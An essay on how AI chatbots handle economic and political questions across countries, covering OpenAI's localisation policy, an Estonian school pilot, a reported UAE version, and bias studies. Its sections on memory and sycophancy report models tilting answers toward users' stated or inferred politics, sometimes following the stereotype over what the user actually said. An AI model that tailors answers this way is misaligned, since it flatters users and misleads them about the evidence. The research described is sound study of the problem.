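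The programme is partly based on support for free markets. OpenAI says it wants to spread "democratic AI", and its examples of democratic principles include "a free market that ensures free competition". OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* also describes the programme as rooted in democratic values and open markets. This is a mild commitment, since most Norwegian social democrats would be comfortable with competitive markets. It is still an economic position, and OpenAI wants its models to have none by default. However, it concerns how OpenAI wants countries to develop and use AI, and doesn't tell ChatGPT what to say about taxes.

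OpenAI's localisation policy, published in February 2026, says that locally relevant AI should respect local laws and reflect "cultural norms and values". In ChatGPT, however, localisation may affect language or tone but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law forces OpenAI to leave something out, ChatGPT must tell the user in each affected response what type of information is missing and why. It must also identify anything added.

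On the health care question, the policy plainly allows ChatGPT to answer in Norwegian and in a Norwegian manner. It must also allow local facts, because Norway's hospitals differ from America's. It doesn't allow ChatGPT to endorse public funding in Oslo just because Norwegians favour it, since the objectivity default applies in every country.

It is much less clear whether the range of mainstream views may change by country. The October 2025 Model Spec tells models to give each view attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support", but doesn't specify whose acceptance counts. If it means acceptance in the user's country, the case for private funding might get one sentence in Oslo and half the answer in Houston, which looks like a change of balance. OpenAI could reply that the February policy protects only the balance of facts, and that views about what government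 should fund are partly about values. But a company could then fit most of an answer to local opinion without breaking the rule.

The limit also covers only the products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers. OpenAI encourages outside developers and organisations that buy ChatGPT subscriptions to follow the same principles, but doesn't require it. Some prohibitions, such as those on mass surveillance and manipulation, cover every deployment.

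### The Estonian pilot and the Emirati version

OpenAI's example of localisation is an app for Estonian upper secondary schools, built on ChatGPT Edu. Estonia's education ministry had first looked for a European model, but an official told The Innovator's *Focus On AI* that the French company Mistral AI did not yet have a product that met the ministry's needs. University of Tartu researchers then worked with OpenAI on the app. Apolitical's *AI Leap* puts the pilot at 154 schools, with about 20,000 students and 4,900 teachers. Students got access in late January 2026, and 7,700 had activated accounts by March.

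The app replies only in Estonian, except in language lessons, and directs students who show signs of distress to Estonian support services. The largest change is to how it teaches. Ordinary ChatGPT writes an essay on Greek gods when a student asks for one, but the Estonian app first asks what the essay is for and whether the student is short of time. Estonian educational psychologists wrote 19 criteria for good tutoring, and the team keeps testing the app against them. A randomised trial is measuring whether students learn more.

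These changes cover language, tone and local facts, as well as a teaching method that doesn't fit neatly into any of the four kinds. Estonians did put some of their values into the app, especially the belief that students should work for an answer. AI Leap also describes an independent ethics review by the University of Tartu, meant to help the programme support the values of Estonian education. But none of the changes sets a range of acceptable views on taxes or health care. The pilot shows that a small country can adapt a leading model to its schools, but it did not test the harder economic cases. Estonia is extending the programme across general and vocational education in the 2026/27 school year, according to Eurydice's *Estonia AI Leap initiative enhance learning and teaching*.

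A version planned for the Emirates would go much further. Albergotti reported in February 2026 that OpenAI was working with G42, an Abu Dhabi company, on a ChatGPT for the country's government, fine-tuned instead of fully retrained. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot's political line would match the monarchy's. If OpenAI agreed to that, it would be localising the political views ChatGPT endorses, and doing so for a ruler instead of a public. The general public in the Emirates would still get the global ChatGPT, apart from content that Emirati law prohibits, and OpenAI planned to tell users when a restriction applied.

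### Minorities, migrants and curious users

Fitting answers to a country's majority can leave out everyone else's views. Some Norwegians presumably oppose public funding, and if the model omits their case, neither they nor their neighbours get to see it put well. In *The Limits of Complex Equality*, Mullenix (1984) similarly argued that Walzer's appeal to shared meanings takes too little account of social diversity and offers no clear way to resolve conflicts.

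A supporter of localisation can answer that a view can be mainstream without being held by a majority. A developer could include any view held by, say, at least one person in twenty, and let local opinion affect only the order and the amount of detail. That would protect most minority views, but it would also make the Norwegian answer more like the American one.

It does less to satisfy critics who say that shared understandings often result from domination. If the rich own a country's newspapers and most of its people have come to believe that the poor deserve their poverty, a survey will record that belief. Walzer answered that powerful elites have often distorted how societies distribute goods, and that a good critic explains and condemns this by appealing to principles the society already holds. Reiner defends Walzer similarly, arguing that traditions are always open to dispute and to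 more egalitarian readings. A person can criticize a society this way, but a model that takes its mainstream from opinion polls can't, because it treats the distorted opinion as the standard.

Migrants raise both a practical and a philosophical difficulty. A Pole might work in Oslo, pay Norwegian tax, vote in Warsaw and write to the model in English. The language of the question is a good guide to the language of the answer. Residence is usually the best guide to which health system applies, and if the model can't tell where the person lives, it can ask or say which country it has assumed. But no comparable fact settles which public's opinions should define the mainstream for this person. Dworkin objected to Walzer that people do not each belong to exactly one moral tradition, and Reiner, who is much more sympathetic to Walzer, calls recent migration a stark test of the theory. Border regions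 and languages spoken in many countries cause the same trouble, since a question in Spanish could come from Madrid, Lima or Houston.

Some users also want to know how people in other countries think. A student in Oslo who grew up with public hospitals may ask about funding because the American system seems strange. An answer confined to Norwegian opinion would mostly repeat what the student has heard at home. Supporters can reply that this is only a default, and that anyone may ask for the American arguments. That helps people who know such arguments exist, but a student who has never heard a serious case for private insurance has little reason to ask for one. A sentence or two on why some Americans defend private insurance would take little away from the Norwegian answer.

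## The cases for following the evidence and for following the user

Public opinion in Norway or Texas doesn't change how rent control, a legal limit on rents, affects the supply of homes. One view is therefore that a model should give the answer that the evidence supports, or that basic rights require, even in countries where most people disagree. Another is that it should take its stance from the person asking rather than from the country or the experts.

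### Separating effects from weights

In February 2021 the Congressional Budget Office, which analyses proposed laws for the US Congress, estimated what would happen if the federal minimum wage rose from $7.25 to $15 an hour. It projected 1.4 million fewer jobs and almost 1 million people lifted out of poverty, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *A new consensus on the minimum wage?* (2021). Those are factual claims, and better research could correct them. How much a lost job matters compared with an escape from poverty is a question of value. The two parts combine as

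$$V = \sum_i w_i\, e_i$$

where $e_i$ is the estimated size of each effect and $w_i$ is the weight somebody gives it, negative for a harm. The policy is worth having if $V$ is above zero. If these two effects were all that mattered, and the second were 0.9 million people, the rise would be worthwhile for anyone who thinks lifting one person out of poverty outweighs losing about 1.6 jobs. No study of wages can show whether it does.

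Other effects, such as higher wages, matter too. *Economists in support of a federal minimum wage of $15 by 2025*, a letter published by the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, put the gain at a total of $107 billion in higher wages for 32 million workers. A weighted sum of effects also handles rights badly. Someone who thinks employers and workers have a right to agree on any wage won't trade that freedom for a fall in poverty, however large.

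Rent control similarly raises both a factual question, how much landlords build, repair and sell after a cap, and a value question, how to weigh a sitting tenant's security against the chances of someone still looking for a flat. Another value question is whether rent control is fair to landlords. The Regulatory Review's *What to Do When the Rent is Too High?* summarises an argument by Spiegelman that rent control lets legislators put the cost of housing policy on a small minority instead of on taxpayers. A person could accept that argument without believing that rent control reduces supply.

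### What economists agree about

The best-known measure of economists' opinion is a panel run by the Clark Center at the University of Chicago. The center's *US Economic Experts Panel* explains that the panel regularly polls more than 80 economists, who vote on statements, say how confident they are and can add comments. The published results usually give confident answers more weight. Since September 2022, the statements have called an effect "substantial" only if it is large enough to matter for the behaviour involved.

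| Statement (shortened) | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012: Limits on rent increases have had a positive impact on the amount and quality of affordable rental housing | 1% | | 95% |
| 2024: A 5% cap on large landlords' yearly rent rises would make middle-income Americans substantially better off over ten years | 2% | 16% | 74% |
| 2024: The same cap would substantially reduce the number of apartments to rent | 72% | | 7% |
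| 2013: A $9 federal minimum wage would cost jobs | 34% | 24% | 32% |
| 2015: A $15 federal minimum wage would lower employment for low-wage workers | 26% | 38% | 24% |
| 2021: A $15 federal minimum wage would lower employment for low-wage workers in many states | 45% | 33% | 14% |

The 2012 figures come from PolicyEd and the 2024 ones from the Clark Center's *Rent Controls and One-armed Economists*. The minimum-wage figures come from *Biden and Krugman Are Misleading the Public about Minimum Wage* (Harsanyi, 2021), an opinion column against the $15 wage. For the 2021 poll, the libertarian Cato Institute gives 50, 34 and 16 percent instead, probably because it used the confidence-weighted results. The rows are therefore not exactly comparable, but that can't explain such a large contrast between the two policies.

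The standard argument is that rent caps help current tenants at first but make it less profitable to build, maintain and let homes, which worsens the shortage behind the high rents. Economists agree much less about a $15 minimum wage. In the Clark Center's 2021 poll, Richard Thaler wrote that the literature suggested minimal effects on employment, while Steven Kaplan thought many workers produce less than $15 an hour. Eric Maskin doubted that economists had the data to judge such a big jump.

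Economists still disagree about minimum wages, despite later evidence. California introduced a $20 hourly minimum wage for fast-food workers in 2024. Christopher Thornberg, an economic consultant, wrote that California's minimum wages were hurting young people from poorer households, but Fortune (2026) reports that other economists were seeing very different results nearly two years after the law passed.

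Expert opinion can also change. The Star Tribune quotes a 1987 editorial, headlined "The Right Minimum Wage: $0", that cited "a virtual consensus among economists" against raising the minimum wage. A model that followed the experts then would have answered much more confidently than the 2013 panel did about a $9 wage. There is some dissent even on rent control, which economists "universally" hate, according to Fortune (2025). In June 2025, The Nation (2025) published a letter from economists supporting Zohran Mamdani's plan to freeze rents for more than 2 million New York tenants. Stanford economist Neale Mahoney sees some merit in price controls, according to another Fortune (2025) article.

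### False balance

*False balance* means presenting two positions as equally well supported when the evidence mostly favours one. Suppose someone in New York asks whether a rent cap would make apartments scarcer, and the model gives half its answer to each side. In the 2024 poll, about ten economists expected a substantial reduction for each one who didn't, so the user would badly misjudge what economists think. An even split would be much less misleading on whether a $15 minimum wage reduces employment, though it would still leave out the third of the panel who were unsure.

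The balanced default can avoid this mistake because OpenAI's objectivity rule already takes evidence into account. The evidence-led view goes further when public and expert opinion conflict. Under that view, the model would tell New Yorkers plainly that most economists expect a rent cap to reduce supply, regardless of how many people had just voted for a rent freeze.

That still doesn't settle whether the city should have a rent cap. The 2024 statements were about middle-income Americans and the next ten years. A 75-year-old tenant who wants to stay near a daughter may care mostly about the next three years. Someone who gives great weight to tenants like that can accept all of the panel's results and still support the cap. Someone else can oppose it even if it works, because it takes money from landlords.

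Following the evidence can also mean giving different answers in different countries. Robert Shimer, another panellist, pointed out that $15 was above the median hourly wage in several American states and would change their economies dramatically. Norway has no general legal minimum wage and relies on agreements between unions and employers. A model that applied the American results to a question from Oslo or Budapest would be using the evidence carelessly, even if it cited economists.

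### What a model could infer from economic and social rights

Some people would base the answer on rights instead of estimated effects. The United Nations' *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights*, a 1966 treaty, commits its parties to ensure the right to form and join trade unions, and recognises a right to social security. The Council of Europe's summary of the treaty also lists rights to the highest attainable standard of physical and mental health and to free, compulsory primary education. Norway and Hungary have ratified the Covenant. The United States signed it in 1977 but has never ratified it, and so is not bound by it.

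A model could therefore tell someone in Oslo or Budapest that, whatever local opinion may be, international law obliges their government to work towards health care and social security for everyone. It could tell someone in Houston that most countries have accepted this duty and that the United States has not. Whether Americans have a right to these things anyway is a moral question. Many libertarians think they don't, because they see a right to care as a claim on other people's work or money.

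The Covenant says much less about how to provide these things. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which monitors it, says that the duty to take steps "neither requires nor precludes any particular form of government or economic system", provided the system is democratic and respects all human rights. It describes the Covenant as neutral between socialist, capitalist and mixed economies. Article 22 of the older Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which *Hedging and Non-Affirmation* (2025) reprints, makes a similar allowance by tying social security to "the organization and resources of each State".

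Either tax-funded hospitals or compulsory private insurance with subsidies for the poor could meet the duty. A model can infer that a government bound by the treaty may not simply leave poor people without care, but not who should own the hospitals or what the top tax rate should be. Even that inference excludes the view, held by some people in Houston, that health care is none of government's business. A rights-led default therefore isn't neutral, but it commits the model to less than the claim that human rights require a national health service.

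*When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) found that models more readily accept limits on economic, social and cultural rights than on civil and political ones. The paper suggests that models may have learned to put freedoms from interference above entitlements to services. The rights that models were readiest to limit only partly fit this explanation, since they included education, which is an entitlement, but also property and freedom of movement, which are freedoms from interference. Simple changes to the prompt also shifted the models' answers, so a developer could not count on a model to defend these rights without training it to do so.

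People who prefer rights to local opinion sometimes worry that fitting a model to local culture will make it worse on rights. Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) tested this in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). They asked five models questions from the World Values Survey and compared the answers with those of people in each country. They then had three models judge whether each answer violated any article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and used the majority verdict.

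| Model | Closeness to WEIRD countries | Answers that violated a right | Answers that violated an economic, social or cultural right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Higher | 11.9% | 5.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | Higher | 13.9% | 5.1% |
| Llama 3 | Higher | 14.7% | 6.8% |
| Qwen | Lower | 14.0% | 6.5% |
| BLOOM | Lower | 15.6% | 7.1% |

The models at the two ends fit the worry, but Llama 3 did worse than Qwen, and GPT-3.5 did about as badly. The survey has only a few hundred questions, so a two-point gap is a handful of answers. Some judgements are also strange. When GPT-4 answered that elections "fairly often" exclude opposition candidates, the judges counted this as a violation of political rights, although the question was about what happens, not what should happen.

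Most of Zhou and colleagues' examples are about gender, such as agreeing that a man who can't father children isn't a real man. Even their example for economic and social rights is about whose job it is to avoid pregnancy. The study gives some reason not to follow local opinion on the treatment of women, but it has little bearing on the welfare state. On health care, Norwegian and Hungarian opinion is closer to the Covenant than American opinion is, so following local views in those two countries could make a model more supportive of economic and social rights.

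### Letting the user set the stance

The person asking already has some of the weights in the formula, and neither a treaty nor a panel of economists can supply them all. The case for a user-led default starts from autonomy. Adults are entitled to reach political judgements from their own values, and a model that reasons from those values helps them do it. The user is also a better source of weights than the country, since most disagreement about the state and the market is within countries. With the Pole who works in Oslo and votes in Warsaw, the model doesn't need to choose which country's public to use as a reference.

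This view has a practical advantage in delegated work such as cutting a town's budget. If the council tells the model to protect services for the poor before grants to business, the model can apply that priority throughout instead of relying on its own political leaning.

Models can already argue from a viewpoint on request. Under a user-led default, a model would keep using the user's viewpoint in later answers, having either read it from an explicit setting or inferred it. In the setting, a user might write, "I care most about keeping people out of poverty, and I distrust big bureaucracies." If the user later asked about welfare reform, the model might favour cash payments over a new agency and cite the setting as the reason. The user could read the setting, change it or switch it off. But many people would probably never fill it in, so the developer would still have to choose a default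 for them.

A model can infer a user's preferences from earlier conversations, perhaps because the user has mentioned a union job or a church. This takes no effort from the user and can serve people who would never open a settings page. But the inference may be wrong, and the user may not know that the model has made one. OpenAI's rule that only an explicit instruction can change the objectivity default is meant to prevent such adjustments.

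### What ChatGPT's memory does to political answers

ChatGPT's memory draws on past conversations even when users haven't asked it to remember anything. In the last days before the November 2026 US midterm elections, researchers at Princeton tested whether this affects its political answers. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), they recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine. A browser extension asked ChatGPT each question through the participant's own account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. One question was "How have the tariffs affected the country?" Another asked for voting advice as someone who cares most about the cost of living.

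Two models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to 3 (favours the Republican side) without being told which answers had used memory. ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice, so the researchers took the average gap between answers with and without memory and subtracted the gap between answers given under the same setting. The remaining gap was 0.12 standard deviations, or about a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale.

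Memory also moved answers towards the participant's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations on average. The judges found that ChatGPT outright recommended how to vote in only 2 of 576 voting-advice answers, both with memory on. Sources and tone hardly differed with and without memory, so the change seems to come from what the answers emphasise. A user would find that hard to notice, especially without a second answer to compare.

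The average effect is small, and the researchers call their analysis preliminary, but individual answers can move much further. A Democrat in Michigan whose main concern was protecting democracy got a neutral answer (0) without memory. With memory, ChatGPT recommended the Democratic candidate, and the answer scored −3. A Republican in Ohio who cared most about drug prices got an answer that scored −1.5 with memory off and 0 with it on, which moved it towards both the user and the middle.

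That second case complicates the researchers' summary, which describes personalised answers as more slanted. Their main measure is how much the slant changes, and a change towards the user can make an answer more balanced if the default leaned the other way. The reported results also don't separate economic questions from the rest.

### Sycophancy on welfare questions

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to go along with a user's stated or implied views instead of giving an independent answer. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) separated what users say they think from what a model assumes about them in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*. They wrote 450 short news items with evidence for both the left and the right. In one, 62 percent of parents return to work within four weeks of a birth, but 48 percent arrange flexible hours or extra unpaid leave with their employers.

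Thirteen models commented on each item under four conditions: with no information about the user, with a description of the user's political group, with a personal statement of opinion, and with both the description and the statement. The groups came from a Pew typology of Americans and included "Progressive Left" and "Faith and Flag Conservatives". Three other model runs scored each comment from −10 (left) to 10 (right). The shift is the score in a condition minus the score with no information.

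The judges also marked four kinds of bias. A comment has *structural* bias if it ignores trade-offs and treats one position as the only defensible one, and *selection* bias if it leaves out one side's facts or arguments. It has *framing* bias if it uses loaded contrasts or adds caveats to only one side, and *normative* bias if it makes moral judgements that go beyond the evidence. The table shows the share of comments with structural bias on welfare topics.

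| Model | No information | Political group only | Opinion only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30% | 28% | 73% | 55% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 23% | 20% | 62% | 44% |
| o4-mini | 29% | 31% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 19% | 52% | 23% | 60% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 32% | 69% | 37% | 75% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 44% | 62% | 43% | 75% |

Llama became far more one-sided when the user stated an opinion, but not when it knew only the user's political group. GPT-OSS did the reverse. A test that used only stated opinions would have made GPT-OSS look fairly safe. "Welfare" here covers health care, education funding and family leave, but also criminal justice, immigration and civil rights. Taxes and the minimum wage fall under "economy", where the pattern was similar. Structural bias rose from 13 to 54 percent for Llama when the user stated an opinion, and from 11 to 41 percent for GPT-OSS when it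 knew the user's group.

These rates are probably higher than they would be if someone asked a neutral question. The prompt told the models to give an opinion, and the versions with a political group said they were writing for a user with that background, which gave them a reason to tailor the answer. GPT-OSS and Gemma 4 also served as judges. On a sample of 100 comments, the judges' stance scores had a correlation of 0.63 with human ratings, which is decent but low enough that many individual scores could be wrong.

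The results for inferred preferences are most troubling when users' opinions don't match their group. When a "Committed Conservative" expressed a left-leaning opinion, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS both moved to the right by nearly seven points. A default that puts the stereotype ahead of what the user just said isn't really led by the user.

The researchers gave five of the models a political persona, which is the closest thing in the study to an explicit setting. The persona explained between 11 and 25 percent of the variation in the models' stances, but at most 1.3 percent of the variation in how far a user could then shift them. An explicit setting might therefore set a model's starting stance without preventing users from shifting it.

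### Hidden values and comfortable answers

Critics say evidence-led answers can present values as findings. In 2026 Mamdani announced a 30 percent discount on basic groceries at new city-owned stores. The Clark Center's *Cheap Groceries?* reports that more than 85 percent of its panel agreed that taxpayers would fund the vast majority of the discount, and that 84 percent thought food assistance would help poorer residents more effectively and at lower administrative cost. It concludes that the panel's "advice to the Mayor is clear" and that the money would do more good as direct support.

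The economists had judged the stores' effects and costs, but the aim came from the write-up. One economist, Aaron Edlin, noted that people feel more dignity when they buy cheap groceries with their own money. Someone who values dignity enough could accept the panel's estimates and still want the stores. A model that repeated the panel's "advice" would have decided for the user how much dignity should count.

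The choice of experts also matters. Nearly three-quarters of the economists in one survey opposed a $15 minimum wage, according to Fox News' *Economists warn $30 minimum wage could kill jobs, spike prices*, whereas signers of the Economic Policy Institute's letter supported it. Opposing a policy is also different from predicting its effects, and even the Clark Center's statements can mix the two. When it asked whether a minimum wage tied to local conditions would be "preferable", Richard Schmalensee replied that the word reflected his own preferences. Abhijit Banerjee asked whether doubled wages with 1 percent less employment should count as a "yes" to lower employment.

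Defenders of the evidence-led view can reply that these are reasons to report evidence better. The model can give the size of each effect, say which economists answered which question, and name the values that would favor each choice. This is a good reply, but in most cases it means the model no longer gives a verdict. Its answer then handles values much as the balanced default does, and differs mainly in how firmly it states the effects.

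The main objection to following the user is that people will hear what they already believe. Someone who distrusts government would keep getting reasons to distrust it, while a neighbour who trusts it would get the opposite. Supporters answer that people have always chosen their own newspapers, and that users could also choose an explicit setting that makes the model argue against their views. Critics doubt that many people would choose it. Persuasion experiments can test whether one-sided answers change people's views, but such answers can also keep people from learning something without changing their views.

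A better reply is to let users set the weights $w_i$ but not the effects $e_i$. An egalitarian and a libertarian who asked about a rent cap would then both learn that most of the panel expected fewer apartments, and the model would help each of them decide how much that matters. Current models don't reliably separate weights from effects. Across all the topics Fu and colleagues tested, a stated opinion raised the share of comments that left out one side's facts or arguments from 9 to 28 percent.

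## Whether one middle position exists across countries

A model that gives everyone the same facts still has to decide how much space to give each view. OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec ties that space to a view's acceptance and the evidence for it, but does not specify whose acceptance counts. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, an early critique of the first version, raises the concern that it let popular opinion determine both attention and truth. A developer can at least survey a single country to find out what people there accept, but applying the same rule across countries gives several different answers.

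### Dividing 300 words about jobs

Take the question "Should government provide a job for everyone who wants one?" In the 2016 ISSP survey, Hungarians were far more likely than Americans to say it definitely should. Suppose a model has 300 words and divides them between the case for a firm guarantee and the case for anything weaker, according to how many people hold each view. If country $c$ has weight $w_c$ (the weights add up to one) and a share $s_c$ of its people want the guarantee, the guarantee gets

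$$n = 300\sum_c w_c\, s_c$$

words.

| Reference public | Share saying "definitely" | Words for a guarantee | Words for anything weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11.4% | 34 | 266 |
| Hungary | 49.6% | 149 | 151 |
| Both, counting each country equally | 30.5% | 92 | 208 |
| Both, counting each person equally | 12.4% | 37 | 263 |
| All 35 countries in the survey | 39.0% | 117 | 183 |

The person in Budapest gets an even split, while the person in Houston gets about two sentences in favour of a guarantee. Pooling the two countries and counting people equally gives almost the American answer rather than a natural compromise, because there are about 35 times as many Americans as Hungarians.

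The result also depends on where the writer draws the line between the sides. Here, people who said government "probably" should provide jobs count as wanting something weaker. If they counted as supporters, the case for government action would get more words in every row. It would get more than half of the Hungarian answer if just 0.5 percent of Hungarians had said "probably", but more than half of the American answer only if almost 39 percent of Americans had.

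A model that gives each side 150 words needs no survey and doesn't have to guess the user's country. But it still has to decide which views to include and how to count them. Suppose the answer adds a third view, that government should offer the unemployed temporary public works instead of a permanent job guarantee. If each view gets 100 words, opponents of a guarantee get 200 of the 300. Which views belong may also depend on the country. A proposal for the state to take over failing factories might have enough support to be included in Budapest but not in Houston.

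### The middle of Swedish politics

Several studies have compared models with a national political spectrum. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, tested six models shortly before Sweden's September 2026 election. They chose 107 political proposals, 97 of them from online quizzes that match Swedish voters with parties. They combined each proposal with 77 writing tasks, such as a speech or a policy brief, in neutral, positive and negative versions. The resulting 24,717 Swedish prompts, each given to all six models, produced 148,302 responses.

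Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rated each text on a five-step scale, from 2 (fully in favour of the proposal) to −2 (fully against it). The researchers averaged the scores for the neutral prompts and compared these averages with the parties' positions on the 97 quiz proposals. The table shows the average distances for five of the eight parties in parliament, ordered from left to right.

| Model | Left Party | Social Democrats | Centre Party | Moderates | Sweden Democrats |
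|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.72 | 1.48 | 1.54 | 1.60 | 1.72 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.72 | 1.45 | 1.58 | 1.60 | 1.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.73 | 1.49 | 1.54 | 1.58 | 1.71 |
| Mistral Large | 1.71 | 1.45 | 1.54 | 1.59 | 1.74 |
| GPT Chat Latest | 1.78 | 1.52 | 1.52 | 1.56 | 1.68 |
| Grok 4.3 | 1.92 | 1.49 | 1.66 | 1.49 | 1.57 |

Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes the models as usually near the middle of Swedish politics, with Grok as the exception. The centre-left Social Democrats were nearest to all six models, but no difference between parties was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Grok differed from the other models on migration, crime and gender, but it was equally close to the Social Democrats and the Moderates, who lead the left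 and right blocs. By this measure, it was as near the Swedish centre as the others.

The distances are weak evidence that the models hold centrist views. A model that wrote only balanced texts would score zero on every proposal. Since the quizzes code each party's position as −2, −1, 1 or 2, that model would be closest to whichever party had the fewest strong positions, regardless of the party's politics. GPT was close to this case, because for 77 of the 107 proposals, most of its texts were neutral or ambivalent.

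A model could also appear to hold a middle position by supporting whatever proposal it was asked to write about. In one of the researchers' examples, the "neutral" prompt asks for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. No model wrote mostly against any neutrally framed proposal, and Grok wrote mostly one-sided texts in favour of 50 of them. The list includes left-wing proposals, such as a wealth tax, and right-wing ones, such as lower corporate tax, so a model that argued for both would look moderate even though each text was one-sided. Bruinsma and colleagues caution against treating support for the proposals as a sign of ideology.

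The study also gives no separate score for economic issues, although it covers many of them, including bank taxes, sick pay and the renationalisation of pharmacies. Gemini 2.5 Flash did all the scoring, and the planned check by human coders was unfinished when the paper came out.

### What Americans see as slanted

*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study in which Andrew Hall and Justin Grimmer of Stanford and Sean Westwood of Dartmouth put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. A group of 10,007 Americans compared pairs of answers and judged their slant, making about 180,000 assessments. They saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a left slant in all eight companies' models, and Democrats saw one in seven companies' models. Averaged over all raters, the ratings of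 Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall reports a later round that used the major models available by late summer 2025. Raters saw every model except Gemini as leaning noticeably left, and Grok as leaning furthest. Democrats saw a left slant in three of the five models for which Hall gives results by party. Republicans, Democrats and independents all gave the highest quality ratings to answers that raters saw as unslanted.

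Because Democrats and Republicans agreed, the result is hard to dismiss as a conservative complaint. But all the raters were American, and they can agree that an answer is left of the American middle without knowing where a Norwegian would place it. Hall proposes basing a model's default worldview on the judgement of the American people. That would be a reasonable way to set a default for American users, but it would give Norwegians and Hungarians a middle chosen by Americans.

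### The Washington Post's test

In June 2026 The Washington Post put the study's questions to six newer models (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). It told the models to answer in no more than 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level, and asked every question five times to check that they were consistent. A reporter marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both.

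The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides 93 percent of the time. GPT-5.5 endorsed higher taxes on the wealthy and single-payer health care, in which one public insurer covers everyone. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model but still gave wholly left-leaning ones more often. OpenAI told the Post that it could not replicate the findings.

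The word limit accounts for much of the result. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?* (2026) repeated the test on two of the models, removing the test's restrictions in stages. The table shows how often each model gave only left-leaning arguments.

| Condition | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's original result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
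| None of the Post's instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No instructions, fringe questions removed | 15.8% | 0% |

The last step also depends on a reference public. It kept a question only if at least 30 percent of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30 percent of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. That removed questions such as whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources. A Norwegian version of the rule might also remove the question about public health insurance.

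Two newer AI models scored the answers more strictly and still found some lean. They rated 67.4 percent of GPT-5.5's answers to the remaining questions at least somewhat left of centre, though only 10.5 percent were solidly left. They rated 81.1 percent of Claude's answers even-handed. The Post's scoring could not detect a lean in answers that mentioned both sides.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in too many ways besides the country to show that the same models are centrist in Sweden and left-wing in the United States because Swedes are further left than Americans.

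| | Swedish study | Stanford study | Washington Post test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Six, tested in July and August 2026 | 24, available by May 2025 | Six, in results published in June 2026 |
| Task | Essays, speeches, posts and other texts in Swedish | Answers to policy questions in English | Answers of up to 30 words to the same questions |
| Issues | 107 proposals, mostly from Swedish election quizzes | 30 American controversies | The same American controversies |
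| Who judged | One AI model | 10,007 members of the public | One reporter |
| Compared with | Positions of eight parties | Raters' own sense of slant | Whether each side's arguments appeared |

One company's products can rank differently between studies. Grok was the furthest left in Hall's late-2025 results but the furthest right on several issues in Sweden. A newer version, different topics or a different kind of judge could each explain the difference.

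The Swedish researchers compare their results with *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025), an American study that used nearly the same method. The American team created the writing tasks that the Swedish team later translated, and tested eight models in November 2024. On 20 issues, they compared the models' texts with the opinions of Democratic and Republican voters who had answered polls on the website iSideWith. The models were closer to Democrats on all but three issues. On a scale from −1 to 1, their average distance was about 0.3 from Democrats and 0.8 from Republicans.

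Bruinsma and colleagues suggest that the contrast partly reflects Sweden's more left-leaning politics. That is plausible, but they tested different models almost two years later and compared them with parties instead of voters. The American prompts also usually named only a subject, such as "capitalism", while the Swedish ones contained a complete proposal. A model is more likely to argue for a proposal than for a subject, which could move its Swedish results towards the middle.

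*Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?* similarly suggests that models aim for moderation from an international perspective that looks liberal to Americans. For example, many conservatives in other English-speaking countries support public health care. If this is right, the same answer could be centrist in Oslo and left-wing in Houston. But models might lean left of the middle in both places. University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports that popular models came out at or left of the centre on a Danish election quiz. Chen and colleagues found models near the centre on economics in three other European countries, but voting most often with left-wing parties overall.

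What a model writes when asked to be neutral also varies with the language of the prompt. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write supporting, opposing and neutral passages on 14 topics in 16 languages. For each model, language and topic, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish the supporting passages from the opposing ones, then used it to place the neutral passages between them. Language explained about five times as much of the systematic variation in where the neutral passages fell as the choice of model did.

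The differences between languages don't show that models adapt to local opinion, because no language was consistently more conservative and the pattern matched measures of cultural values no better than chance. Every model received the same translated phrases, so the translations may have caused some of the differences. Only 12 percent of the variation was systematic, and the rest came from changes such as how the prompt described the subject. A developer that wants one balanced answer everywhere therefore can't assume that translating the prompt will produce it.

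### Which middle to use

A national middle has the advantage of reflecting the views of the people who vote on a policy and pay for it. Its main weakness is that it shifts when politicians change their positions. Republicans used to be more sceptical of tariffs than they are now, so a model that followed the American middle would have had to become more favourable to tariffs, even if the evidence about their effects had stayed the same.

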